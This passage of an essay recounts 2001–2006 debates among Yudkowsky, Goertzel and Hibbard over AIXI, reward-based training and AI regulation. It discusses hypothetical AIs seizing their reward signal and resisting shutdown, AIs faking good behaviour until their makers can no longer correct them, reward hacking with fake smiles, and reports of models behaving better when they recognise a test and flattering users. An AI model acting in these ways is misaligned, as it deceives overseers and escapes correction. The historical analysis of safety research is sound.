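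AIXI suited him because its definition is complete. It combines two older theories. Decision theory describes how to choose the action with the best expected result when the agent knows how likely each result is. Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies those likelihoods when the agent doesn't know them. It treats every computer program that could have produced the agent's observations so far as a possible explanation of the world, and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count for more.

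Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, one of ten bits and one of twelve. The shorter has four times the weight, so it counts for 80 per cent and the longer for 20. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 if the agent turns left and 0 if it turns right. The longer predicts 0 for left and 3 for right. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, so the agent turns left. AIXI does this with every program that fits, and it compares whole sequences of future actions instead of single steps.

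No computer could finish that calculation. AIXItl, the bounded version, considers only programs up to length l and running time t. Hutter described it as more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits, but the time it needs grows in proportion to t × 2ˡ. Raising the length limit by ten bits makes it about a thousand times slower. A limit of 1,000 bits, about as much information as a short text message, gives roughly 10³⁰¹ programs to try.

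Nobody could build AIXI, but that did not matter for Yudkowsky's purposes. He called it an "acid test of your intuitions", because a given behaviour either follows from its definition or does not. He asked whether Goertzel would accept a "practice loss" if Yudkowsky could demonstrate that Goertzel's strategy, applied to AIXI, would wipe out the human species, and Goertzel had not spotted this. Goertzel would not have to stop work on Novamente, only admit that he was not yet ready to create an AI beyond the human level. Yudkowsky said he had one practice loss on his own record and had changed his behaviour because of it.

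In that message he did not spell out the fatal flaw, but one is easy to find. AIXI only maximises its reward signal. Trainers who reward kindness will get kindness for as long as they control the reward. Once AIXI can seize the signal, it gets more reward by doing so, and it then has to protect the signal from anything that might interrupt it, including people who might switch AIXI off. Until then, the trainers would see only good behaviour. A speaker at a later talk said more briefly that AIXI gets rid of all the humans and gets a brick, presumably to hold down the reward button. Goertzel's proposal to reinforce the right behaviour looks, at least in outline, like the same training procedure.

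*AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* preserves Goertzel's own explanation of AIXI to the list from the previous November. He wrote that one could handle many definitions of intelligence in roughly the same way, and that "It doesn't always matter exactly what the quantity being maximized is". That is fair for the mathematics he was describing, but the quantity matters a great deal to anyone living near the machine. The reservation he stated was about computation, which is a reason to doubt that AIXI would work but not a reason to think it safe.

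When Yudkowsky proposed the test, Goertzel said that he had not thought very hard about AIXI's implications. He said that what he had or had not spotted about it "doesn't mean very much to me", because he and his team had spent much more time on Novamente and understood it far more deeply. Yudkowsky answered that he had not thought about AIXI for long either, but had seen three basic differences between it and the kind of mind he wanted as soon as he read the definition. He argued that anyone who knew how to create a piece of mental behaviour should be able to see at once whether AIXI had it. He concluded that if Goertzel could not spot a deadly structure in AIXI, Goertzel did not know how to build a safe one in Novamente.

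The test seems a reasonable check of one skill, noticing what an agent will do when its makers can no longer correct it. It is less clear what failing it would show about Novamente, which had many interacting parts and a limited computer to run on, because someone can overlook a problem in another person's equations and still understand his own program. The test was also one-sided, since Yudkowsky named no result that would count in Goertzel's favour.

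Yudkowsky had found another flaw in AIXI, unrelated to Friendliness. He told the list that there was a fair challenge, scored purely by reward, that humans could easily solve and AIXItl could not. Legg guessed wrongly that it involved Gödel statements, which are true but which a given formal system cannot prove. Yudkowsky explained that people cannot strictly prove such statements either, and that AIXItl would learn to recognise them from its rewards, probably better than people do.

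His actual example was a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Someone who plays against an exact copy of himself can reason that the copy will do whatever he does, and so cooperate. AIXI cannot reason this way because it has no means of reflecting on itself. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes Yudkowsky's later, broader form of the objection. AIXI assumes that only observations and actions pass between its own thinking and the world it is trying to predict. A real AI would be a physical part of that world, which could change or damage it in ways the theory leaves out.

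These were good observations, and they helped show that Yudkowsky knew the subject. But they describe ways AIXI differs from anything a person could build, which makes AIXI an odd guide to Novamente.

### Unpublished theory and unavailable time

Goertzel agreed that AI morality was "a deep and nonobvious challenge" and said Yudkowsky had done a great job of demonstrating this. But he did not agree that anything Yudkowsky had published showed that AI morality had no significant chance of going right by accident. "That is correct", Yudkowsky replied, explaining that his conclusion came from a theory he had not written down, which was "too simple to be explained in anything shorter than a book".

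He did state his conclusion, which was that a moral AI must contain a "critical string" of information too long to turn up by chance. He said the only ways to get it were to transfer it from existing humans or to repeat human evolution with impossible precision. He also denied that a lower standard would be much easier to meet. His example was an AI that spared humanity but left people wishing for a billion years that they had written it slightly differently. Such an AI would need a shorter string, he said, but getting that string right would take just as much theoretical mastery.

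The probability of hitting on a particular string of 100 bits at random is about one in 10³⁰, though nobody had measured how long the string needed to be. Goertzel wanted to teach an AI its values, not choose them at random, and Yudkowsky allowed that the string could come from existing humans. The question was whether teaching would transfer it. Yudkowsky's best reason for doubt, which he had stated in public, was that a selfish AI could learn what its teacher wants to see without coming to want the same things.

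He asked for a kind of trust on the rest. Most people, he wrote, expect any sound conclusion to be explainable on the spot, and treat an expert whose reasoning is too long to follow as either a witch doctor or a fraud. He thought they should check whichever of the expert's conclusions they could, and use the results to judge how likely the others were to be right. The flaw he described in AIXI was meant as one such check. It rested on something he called a "Golden correlation", which he had explained to only two other people, but Goertzel could see from the example that the theory had produced something.

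This is sensible advice about experts in established fields, where other experts can check the work. Here there was one expert, and the checkable results were about AIXI, while the conclusion Goertzel had to take on trust was about any AI built by his methods. Yudkowsky admitted that someone dealing with a distant expert must also consider "the possibility that you're being bamboozled". His own example was international politics, where he neither understood the subject nor trusted those who did, and he concluded, "I end up not knowing". Goertzel had said much the same about the need for a theory of AI morality.

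Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed about what to do without a theory of safety. Yudkowsky thought that people who lacked such a theory could not work out how dangerous it was to lack one, and that it was prudent to assume they needed it. Goertzel could answer that if nobody yet knew enough to formulate the theory, they might wait for it forever.

Goertzel said he was busy and was typing at about 90 words a minute between other tasks. In half an hour he had to leave for a meeting about possible funding for Novamente, and then he had to finish a paper on gene networks. If the practical work succeeded, he hoped that in a couple of years he could spend 80 per cent of his time on pure AGI instead of 30 per cent. Yudkowsky was somewhat sympathetic, but he wrote that "I was feeling really tired that day" was one of the most likely epitaphs for the human species, and that being too tired to discuss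 the danger was evidence that Goertzel was not ready.

Goertzel's lack of time makes it unfair to judge his research programme by what he could work out between meetings, but the problem was a lasting one that came from how he paid for the work. In December 2004 he was still relying on consulting, and his non-profit institute was trying to raise $80,000 so that, by the end of 2005, Novamente could control a body in a simulated world and talk to other characters there. He hoped to learn from a young AI of this sort. In a draft of his book on the design, he answered the main complaints of early readers who thought AGI possible, none of which concerned the machine's goals. These readers said that the design had too many parts, lacked a powerful enough learning algorithm, and relied too much on built-in rules and explicit logic.

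The Singularity Institute (SIAI) had meanwhile made it policy to wait. Its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), told donors in May that the theory of Friendly AI "must be sufficiently complete before the project can responsibly begin". All the money from the appeal would go towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky, who was working on the theory. The first major donor had pledged $2,000. Each man's income fitted his opinion, since Goertzel needed investors and customers who wanted working software, while Yudkowsky needed donors who believed that theory came first. The sums were so small that money is unlikely to explain much of what either man believed, though it did affect how they spent their time.

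Yudkowsky saw the danger of relying on investors more readily than the danger of relying on donors. In late December 2004 Justin Corwin, who was trying to attract support for Voss's company, posted an essay to SL4 on the economic value of AI, in which he set safety aside as unhelpful for that kind of planning. Yudkowsky replied that venture capitalists never ask about the survival of the species, so a person who spends his time persuading them gradually stops thinking about it. He argued that nobody could add the concern later, because "the time to care was right at the beginning", before the plan existed.

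He also objected that people counted their doubts about AI more than once. Suppose someone is 60 per cent sure that a coin is biased to land heads nine times in ten. If it is, the probability of three heads in a row is about 0.73, and allowing once for the doubt gives 0.44. Someone who applies the doubt again at every toss gets 0.16. Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers made this mistake about catastrophe. They called powerful AI likely, then treated each of its consequences as remote because powerful AI was uncertain. He argued that a builder planning for success should assume it and ask what happens next.

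In the same message, Yudkowsky told Corwin that nobody can say how difficult a problem is without knowing exactly how to solve it. This rule is a problem for his own position, because he had not solved Friendly AI yet was certain that it was harder than AI. He could defend the comparison, since every Friendly AI is also an AI and therefore cannot be easier to build. But the case for waiting depends on how much harder it is. If the difference were small, builders could work on safety as they went along.

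### What a theory would have to do

In January 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that he was waiting for a tested, accurate model of the AI that puts essentially all of the probability on Friendly outcomes (Yudkowsky 2005, *Technical definitions of FAI*). The assurance would hold given the starting code and data, and chips that worked as their designer said they did. A warm feeling about the design would not count, nor would a model so vague that it fitted whatever the AI did.

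Requiring that kind of certainty can limit an AI's ability to improve itself. The previous October, the AGI list had discussed a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for an AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such an AI would miss every improvement it could not prove. Goertzel preferred systems that chance or contact with the world could push into states nobody could predict from their starting assumptions. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he granted that this brought "significant and obvious risks". By then both men could see the trade-off, and Goertzel was willing to accept more risk than Yudkowsky was.

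Goertzel also worked on the theoretical side. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) dealt with the ethics of creating minds greater than our own, the politics of the research, and how to make an AI that respects people's choices. A year earlier, Yudkowsky had hoped to provoke this sort of effort. He had written to Goertzel that proving people wrong seldom accomplished much, and that he needed builders to feel a genuine fear of being wrong. He did not know how to make them feel it, but if he could convince everyone except the builder, the builder might be "alarmed enough by the apparent PR damage" to work out a firm theory to prove him wrong. It is impossible to tell whether Goertzel wrote the essay for this reason, since he had already been writing about machine morality before the exchange.

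Legg raised a more practical objection in 2008, in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the theory to take longer than building the first powerful AGI. He thought a small group working on a harder version of the problem, with fewer of the available methods, was unlikely to finish first, and that if it didn't, its work would probably not affect the future of humanity. He wanted to maximise the safety of whichever AGI came first. He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety and which almost certainly would.

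Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness was AGI research with large parts of the design space ruled out as unstable, not a separate module that could be left until later. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, said there was no point in building AGI sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome. But he also thought that if doom were 99.9 per cent likely, people should use a design with a one per cent chance of working. That brings him close to Legg's position, and makes much of the argument about how soon somebody else would succeed. A theorist with fifty years to spare could refuse to compromise, but Legg did not think anyone had that long.

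### "If Novamente should ever cross the finish line"

In January 2005 Yudkowsky said bluntly of Goertzel's project that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die." He had also used the image of a finish line in the 2003 exchange, to mean the point at which a builder succeeds. He added that if he did not believe this, he would be working for Goertzel "this instant". That makes his warning more credible, since he had spent years hoping somebody would build AGI and was refusing to help a man who was trying.

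The remark became awkward when SIAI made Goertzel its director of research. In 2010 a LessWrong commenter quoted it and asked how the two men had resolved their differences, and how SIAI could persuade anyone to give up building AGI while its own research director was helping with a project in China. Yudkowsky replied that he and Goertzel were "both convinced the other is mostly harmless". When someone asked how much of this harmlessness came from a sane way of thinking and how much from perceived impotence, Yudkowsky wrote, "Wholly perceived impotence". So he still thought that Novamente would kill everyone if it worked, but he did not think it would work.

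A few years later, shortly before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, another critic cited the line to accuse MIRI of baselessly insinuating that its competitors were going to destroy the world. Someone defending MIRI replied that there was "nothing special about Goertzel here", and that MIRI had argued over hundreds of pages that AGI would be an extremely powerful weapon and that Friendly AI was extremely difficult. The defender compared this to Leo Szilard pointing out that nuclear chain reactions could be hugely destructive even if they were also useful in power plants, and said it was not mudslinging. The critic accepted that the stakes were high, but replied that the same had been true, on a smaller scale, of computer operating systems, whose makers had spread fear about one another's products.

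Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, is a good example of someone who warned about a technology that he also understood and wanted to develop. Comparing Yudkowsky to him is weaker as a defence of Yudkowsky's evidence. By 1939 physicists could measure whether uranium gave off enough neutrons to keep a reaction going, so they did not have to trust Szilard's unpublished reasoning. Goertzel could make no such measurement on Novamente. The critic was also right that harming reputations was part of Yudkowsky's method. Although the warning applied to every AGI built without a theory, Yudkowsky had told Goertzel two years earlier that he hoped to make builders feel the damage to their reputations. "Baseless" is unfair, because the selfish AI is a real argument and Yudkowsky plainly believed his conclusion. But he had not published enough to justify the certainty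 of "we all die", a complaint Goertzel would make at length in his 2010 essay on the "Scary Idea".

Evidence from language models has since given both men some support. In 2025 and 2026 developers found that some models could recognise a test and behaved better during it, which is the reason Yudkowsky gave for distrusting good behaviour in training. But they found this out by experimenting on real systems, as Goertzel had expected, and some models revealed it by writing in their reasoning that they seemed to be in a test, which the selfish AI of 2003 never did. Most of the safety methods now in use, such as training on human ratings and monitoring a model's written reasoning, also came from work with actual models, and nobody has produced the complete theory that Yudkowsky wanted to see first. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run an AI company, repeated Goertzel's complaint when they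 wrote that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on "vague theoretical arguments" instead of evidence. Goertzel was right on the narrower point that builders could learn useful things about safety before they had a theory. Whether they can learn enough is still open, because the failure Yudkowsky described comes only once an AI has nothing left to fear from its makers.

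## 2001 to 2006: warn the public or trust a small team?

Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much a builder should know before starting, but both assumed that the builder would decide. Bill Hibbard instead wanted voters to control superhuman machines. He worked on scientific visualization at the University of Wisconsin and had been thinking about such machines since he took a course on AI in 1969.

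### Machines that want people to be happy

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years. They would run on the servers behind everyday objects, and because a network becomes more valuable as more people join it, one or a few would probably end up in constant contact with everyone. Pets understand their owners about as well as people would understand such a machine. Because people could not follow its reasoning, they had to get its motives right.

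He distrusted rules because he could imagine "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed giving the machines emotions instead. First, people would train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Then they would build the result permanently into a more powerful machine, as the signal that rewarded or punished everything it did. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness, so that it would not pursue only immediate happiness.

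Hibbard foresaw some of the problems, such as a machine rewarded for average happiness that might let unhappy people die, or kill them. If nine people rate their lives at 8 and a tenth rates his at 2, the average is 7.4, and the tenth man's death raises it to 8. Hibbard wanted the machine to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children, and to have no interests of its own.

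He agreed with Joy that nobody could ban intelligent machines, because voters would not give up "wealth without work". But he thought they would gladly support a law requiring the machines to love people, since they already liked safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

### A rule and an agency to enforce it

On 9 May 2003, Hibbard took the argument to SL4 and the AGI list. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003) began with politics. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He relied instead on the most advanced projects attracting the brightest researchers, who he thought were most likely to handle the problem well.

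Hibbard replied that the researchers would not be the ones choosing. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing five billion dollars, not five thousand, and the companies and governments that owned them would want profits or military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force these owners to protect everyone else, and that the movement would need an agency to monitor the work and enforce the rules. He also complained that the guidelines left programmers to define words such as "good" and "mistaken", so an owner could define them to suit himself. As he predicted, the most capable AI came from organizations that could spend billions on computers.

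Yudkowsky replied that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world on purpose: "The problem is people doing it by accident." He argued that anybody who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it values that represented all of humanity. He found it hard to believe that such a person would use the skill for something as "small and mean" as a company's profits. He thought anybody with less skill would lose control of the AI whatever they wanted from it, so people who fought over its values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

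The second half of this argument is much better than the first. A greedy owner and a generous one may well be equally unable to control an AI. But many very skilled people have worked for selfish or cruel employers, and Yudkowsky gave no good reason why AI should be different. He no longer believed that a superintelligence would automatically be good, but he still seemed to believe something similar about programmers.

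He also denied that a law could force anyone to build a Friendly AI. He could not yet write guidelines that would keep a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them. He thought Hibbard's politics assumed a different kind of AI, one that improved at about the same rate for everybody and whose morality a government inspector could judge from its design. Hibbard denied saying that any of this would be easy. He pointed out that government workers already regulated nuclear power, and said that without democratic control unsafe AI was "a sure thing".

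Goertzel thought the two were really arguing about the speed of takeoff. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff and did not find that very reassuring. Hibbard expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. He thought the machines would surprise and frighten people during that time, and that politicians would then act. He did not want regulation yet, because nobody was close to real intelligence and rules would only get in the way of experiments.

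On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. Yudkowsky said that no supporter of AI regulation had yet managed this. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of politics, law or policing, but attempted an answer.

His draft applied to any machine that could learn and carry out at least N operations per second. He guessed that N might be 10¹⁵, which he thought was low enough that no machine below the limit would be much more intelligent than a person. A machine covered by the draft "must have 'human happiness' as its only initial reinforcement value", and a program trained by experts in human behaviour would recognise that happiness. Harmless programs above the limit could apply for exemptions.

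He offered two ways of enforcing it. Under the strict version, the government would run the only permitted project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, with several competing designs. Chips above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N would go only to inspected server centres, or would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate. The police would cultivate informers, because ambitious projects need many people and such people "get into feuds and turn each other in". Treaties would cover other countries. Under the milder version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors on their design teams, and the designers would have to prove their machines complied.

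Hibbard listed several developments that could undermine the scheme. Quantum computing might give anyone with $100 million access to 10³⁰ operations per second, Novamente might reach human intelligence with a ten-thousandth of the computing power he had assumed, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStations.

Hibbard's numbers are now out of date. A single high-end AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and ordinary phones have passed the 10¹² at which he thought chips would stop improving. But people who want to control AI still propose similar rules, such as licences, inspected data centres and restrictions on chips, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a computation threshold to determine which models need extra oversight. Hibbard had therefore met half of the challenge by naming a rule that officials could at least try to enforce, and Yudkowsky attacked the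 other half.

### Voters and legislators

Within two hours, Yudkowsky replied, "There is no divine right of democracy". He argued that voting gave people "the illusion of infallibility" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He considered the reward in Hibbard's rule fatal, and said Hibbard had just demonstrated one of the ways democracy's faults would kill people. He added that he would ban Hibbard's design if he were inclined to pass regulations.

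The objection is fair, but it applies to only one clause. If every project makes its own mistakes, one might get lucky, whereas a law that prescribes the wrong design makes every project repeat the same mistake. But Hibbard was one scientist answering an email, and he had said that experts would need to rewrite his draft, so it is odd to blame Congress for its flaws. The licences and chip controls would also have worked with a different safety standard, or with a rule that nobody could proceed until somebody had a good theory. Yudkowsky's views pointed towards that last rule, and MIRI now asks governments for something close to it.

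Other subscribers doubted the voters themselves. A week earlier Samantha Atkins, who found Hibbard's faith in voters touching, had written that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and could "barely understand simple algebra".

Hibbard collected and answered the more practical objections. When people on SL4 said that government employees were too stupid to understand AI designs, he cited the physicists of the Manhattan Project. They also said that rules would slow down honest projects and let an outlaw win. He replied that an outlaw would have to hide his computers and staff, while the government could outspend any secret group. He had less to say about countries that refused to regulate. He called this "a disturbing problem" and hoped that non-democracies would continue to disappear, but that has not happened.

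On the page where he keeps his critique, Hibbard later accused SIAI of "contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the general public". He wrote that it reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s, whose movement also claimed to act for humanity but thought little of actual humans, and that such movements always cause misery when they get power. As evidence of this contempt, he linked to the messages from Atkins and Yudkowsky, both cut down to the passages that supported his point. Only Yudkowsky's message carried the institute's name.

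The quotations support the charge fairly well as a description of tone, but they do not settle who was right, because the two sides were defending different things. Hibbard argued that anyone who respected people enough to want a safe Singularity for them should also get their consent. Voters do not need algebra to decide whether to risk death for easy wealth. Yudkowsky was talking about whether the machine would work, and a unanimous vote for a badly designed AI would not make it any safer. The two points are compatible, but anyone who accepts both has to find a way to let the public refuse the risk without letting it write the technical specification. Hibbard's inspectors were a crude attempt at this, and Yudkowsky did not offer an alternative.

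### Smiles and smiley faces

Yudkowsky had also explained the problem with rewarding a machine for signs of happiness. The machine could get the same reward by drugging people, or from "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. The machine would behave well until it had the power to replace people, like the selfish AI in his argument with Goertzel.

Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine, unlike a simple reflex, would build a model of the world and connect human happiness with family, food, freedom and useful work. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that his understanding of the world did not suggest "replacing her with a doll and a tape recording".

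They returned to this in June 2006, after Yudkowsky posted drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom and Milan Ćirković were editing. Hibbard complained to SL4 and three other lists that, in the chapter on AI, Yudkowsky quoted the 2001 column and then told a story about the US Army training a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The pictures with tanks happened to have been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's reward would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

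The tank story is weak evidence, since Yudkowsky could not find a first-hand report of it. Hibbard objected instead that he had never proposed to use the Army's kind of network. He also argued that any machine able to build such pictures would surely recognise human expressions better than people do, so it would not be fooled by a smiley face.

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer on 12 June. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person, since even a trivial program can tell two pictures apart by their pixels. The important question is which pictures the machine counts as examples of its goal, and the pictures do not contain that information.

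He illustrated this with two sets of data. In training, the machine is given three human smiles, which its teachers label good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, which they label bad. It is later given eighteen new items, including two human smiles, three molecular smiley faces, some galaxies and some tiny factories. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort these items into good and bad, and the fifteen training labels alone do not rule out any of them. Both "human smiles are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" fit the training labels perfectly. The rule the machine learns depends on how it was built to generalise, which its teachers may not know.

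More training would not help, because a young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so its teachers have no chance to mark them as bad. By the time the AI can make them, it can make enough to fill a galaxy, and those smiles would far outweigh the teachers' few frowns.

By then Hibbard had changed his proposal. In a 2004 paper, he let the machine's recognition of happiness change over time. One part of the machine would keep learning what humans and their happiness looked like, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. A second part would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for happiness as the first part currently understood it. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the machine could now fill space with tiny loudspeakers saying "Yes! Good job!"

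Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether reinforcement learning had to fail at being intelligent or at being friendly, and invited him to attack a stronger version of the idea. In the version Hibbard suggested, the machine would give unhappiness more weight than happiness and treat every dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it had no reason to kill miserable people. Yudkowsky compared these refinements to "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic".

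In his last long reply, Hibbard argued that reinforcement learning describes a general problem that many different methods might solve. He gave evolution and science as examples, since successful predictions reinforce scientific theories. Yudkowsky therefore could not refute all of reinforcement learning, he argued, by pointing to one weak method. Hibbard also called the scenario inconsistent because it needed a machine clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to know what a human was. He argued that people agree very widely about what counts as a human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to agree too.

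Hibbard's answer fails at the last step. Builders can only reward evidence of agreement, such as a person saying yes, and the machine may find another way to produce that evidence. Knowing what its makers meant does not solve the problem. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that nobody gives the AI its program to check and return if it seems wrong, because "The AI *is* the code." A machine may understand exactly why people object to being replaced by mannequins and still get its reward from mannequins.

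But Hibbard was right that Yudkowsky had not proved his conclusion. The two data sets show that a learner can pick the wrong rule, but not that every learner will or how often it happens, so they do not support Yudkowsky's 2003 phrase "invariably fatal". Systems trained on enormous amounts of human writing and photographs have since become good at sorting things as people do, as Hibbard predicted. Language models trained on human approval have also learned to flatter their users, which is a small case of what Yudkowsky predicted. The second result matters more for safety, because flattery gets worse when a system understands people well.

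Hibbard himself partly came around to this view. His list of writings in *The Reductionist Apocalypse* includes a May 2012 paper on AIs that value the state of the world as their own model represents it, which should give them no reason to deceive themselves with false signals. That September he added a note called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column". In December another of his papers won the Singularity Institute's prize for work on AGI safety, and he became a research associate of the organization he had accused of contempt for ordinary people. But in 2016 he wrote that he had long considered the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones.

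### Is a published idea fair game?

Part of Hibbard's complaint in June 2006 was about how Yudkowsky had treated his ideas. He asked Yudkowsky not to confuse them with the Army's, not to assume that Hibbard would carry them out badly, and not to criticise a version that Hibbard had already replaced.

Yudkowsky explained why he had singled out Hibbard when many AI researchers had made similar mistakes. The book's editors wanted him to quote specific people. Most of the others had made the mistake in conversation or on mailing lists, and nobody expects an email written in half an hour to meet the standard of a journal paper. So he read Hibbard's book online and then searched Hibbard's articles for a passage to quote. He would have preferred to use AIXI again, but explaining it would have taken too long.

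Yudkowsky said that he had chosen the passage because it came from "a peer-reviewed AI journal". It came from a column in a computer-graphics magazine, which Hibbard opened by saying that it was about machine intelligence "rather than visualization". The 2004 paper that Hibbard wanted him to use instead was written for a symposium of an AI society, so it met that standard at least as well. Yudkowsky refused to switch for a different but reasonable reason, which was that no paragraph in the 2004 paper introduced the idea as clearly to an outsider.

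He tried to hold himself to the same rule. He wrote that he would not like to see *Creating Friendly AI* quoted as an example of what not to do, but that he had published it and it was a legitimate example. He would insist only that the critic say he had moved on. He offered Hibbard a footnote with a link to his reply, and asked subscribers what they thought was fair. The draft of 31 August 2006 includes the footnote, which also says that the 2004 proposal replaced the earlier one.

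Scholars could hardly correct one another if authors could bar discussion of their own old mistakes. Yudkowsky also gave readers a way to check his account.

His way of choosing an example had a drawback, though. In the August draft, Yudkowsky (2006) opened by saying that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it", and later presented Hibbard as someone who had done so. But Hibbard had made a definite proposal under his own name, when most AI researchers in 2001 had published nothing about how to make a powerful machine safe. If critics spare people who say nothing, or who say it only by email, then a researcher who cares about his reputation has a reason to keep his ideas about safety vague, even though the field needed more definite proposals, including wrong ones.

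### Should SIAI build anything?

The Singularity Institute (SIAI) did try to warn the public in these years. In 2004 it launched *3 Laws Unsafe*, a website about the faults of Asimov's laws, for the release of the film *I, Robot* that July. SIAI's executive director, Tyler Emerson, welcomed the film as a chance to interest a wider audience in both the dangers and the benefits of strong AI. When SIAI hired him in March, it told its supporters that he would build a community with the resources "to develop Friendly AI". So publicity was partly a way to find people and money for the institute's own project.

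Wei Dai questioned that project in 2004. He suggested to SIAI that it might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and exploring other routes to the Singularity, such as studying human cognition and planning how to raise human intelligence once the technology existed. He quoted the message in 2025 in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, which argued that SIAI's plan had been a bad one from the start. Unlike Hibbard, he was not asking anyone to trust Congress, because SIAI could have followed his advice without new laws. If human intelligence had been raised first, people might have done a better job of building Friendly AI later.

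Yudkowsky's main reason for building AGI was that somebody else would do it anyway. He expected a hard takeoff and believed laws were useless. If he was right, a warning would at best delay the disaster, and only a team that understood the problem could prevent it. By 2008 he was also saying that humanity was too inattentive to support projects to enhance human intelligence, while computers kept getting more powerful.

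In the published chapter, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced humans built a Friendly AI first, but that he would not slow down to wait for them. He reasoned that his work would have done no harm if AI proved much harder than human enhancement, but that waiting could be fatal if AI proved easier.

This is a good argument for working on the theory but a weaker one for planning to build the machine, because a small team might run a flawed design, believing it had solved the problem. And if human enhancement lacked support because people were not paying attention, that was a reason to tell them more, as Wei Dai had also suggested.

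In May 2006, shortly before the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether SIAI intended to build AI before anyone else and "take over the world before governments have time to react" (*a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard, 2006). If not, he asked, how would it enforce its design without governments? He had already complained, in a message about the Summit and regulation (Hibbard, 2006), that the conference had no speaker in favour of regulating AI, and had suggested the sociologist James Hughes.

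SIAI's newer theory, Collective Volition, dealt with only part of this. Yudkowsky now wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and to act on that. Hibbard had objected in December 2005, in his *SIAI CV critique*, that the AI might fail to work this out and decide not to create any superintelligent minds, which would not stop other people from creating them by other methods. The theory also gave the public no veto, since the team would decide whether to switch the AI on, although everyone's wishes would count once it was running.

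## 2004 to 2009: moderation, money and scientific respectability

In June 2006 Hibbard attacked SIAI's ideas at length on SL4, the list Yudkowsky founded, and nobody stopped him. At the end of August Yudkowsky banned another critic from the list, Richard Loosemore, who thought nobody could prove an AI safe. Six years later Loosemore was still angry about the ban and cited it as evidence that SIAI suppressed dissent.

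### SL4's rules and the Loosemore ban

SL4's published policy described its moderation as "sniper-based". A subscriber, Mike Deering, had expected the moderators to act like sheepdogs herding stray members but found them more like "a sniper picking off the fringe", and the policy quoted his remark as an exact summary of how the list worked. The rules justified this strictness by the time it saved readers. With 200 readers, a writer who spent one extra minute to save each of them two seconds would save them more than six minutes in total.

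The rule that mattered most to critics was the ban on rehashing the basics. Anyone who raised a question the list had already discussed, or one they should have known the answer to, could be referred to the archives. This is sensible when a newcomer doubts evolution, but it favours whoever decides what counts as basic, because someone who disagrees with the accepted answer to a basic question looks much like someone who has not done the reading.

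Loosemore was in this position. He complained that SIAI assumed a superintelligence would run on a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome so the machine can pursue the highest score. He thought that a mind built this way would probably be too unstable to reach even human intelligence, and that a different kind of motivation might be extremely stable and therefore safe. Hibbard had accepted that the danger was real and argued about the remedy, whereas Loosemore's argument, if right, meant that much of SIAI's work was about machines that would never function.

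The quarrel that led to the ban was about psychology. On 3 May 2006 Yudkowsky shared part of a book chapter on the mistakes people make when they judge global risks. It used a famous experiment about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The mistake matters for predictions about AI because a detailed story about the future sounds more convincing than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely.

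Loosemore (2006) objected the same day in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*. He argued that in ordinary conversation, people who are offered "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" take the former to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading they are comparing 4 per cent with 1 per cent, and their answer is correct.

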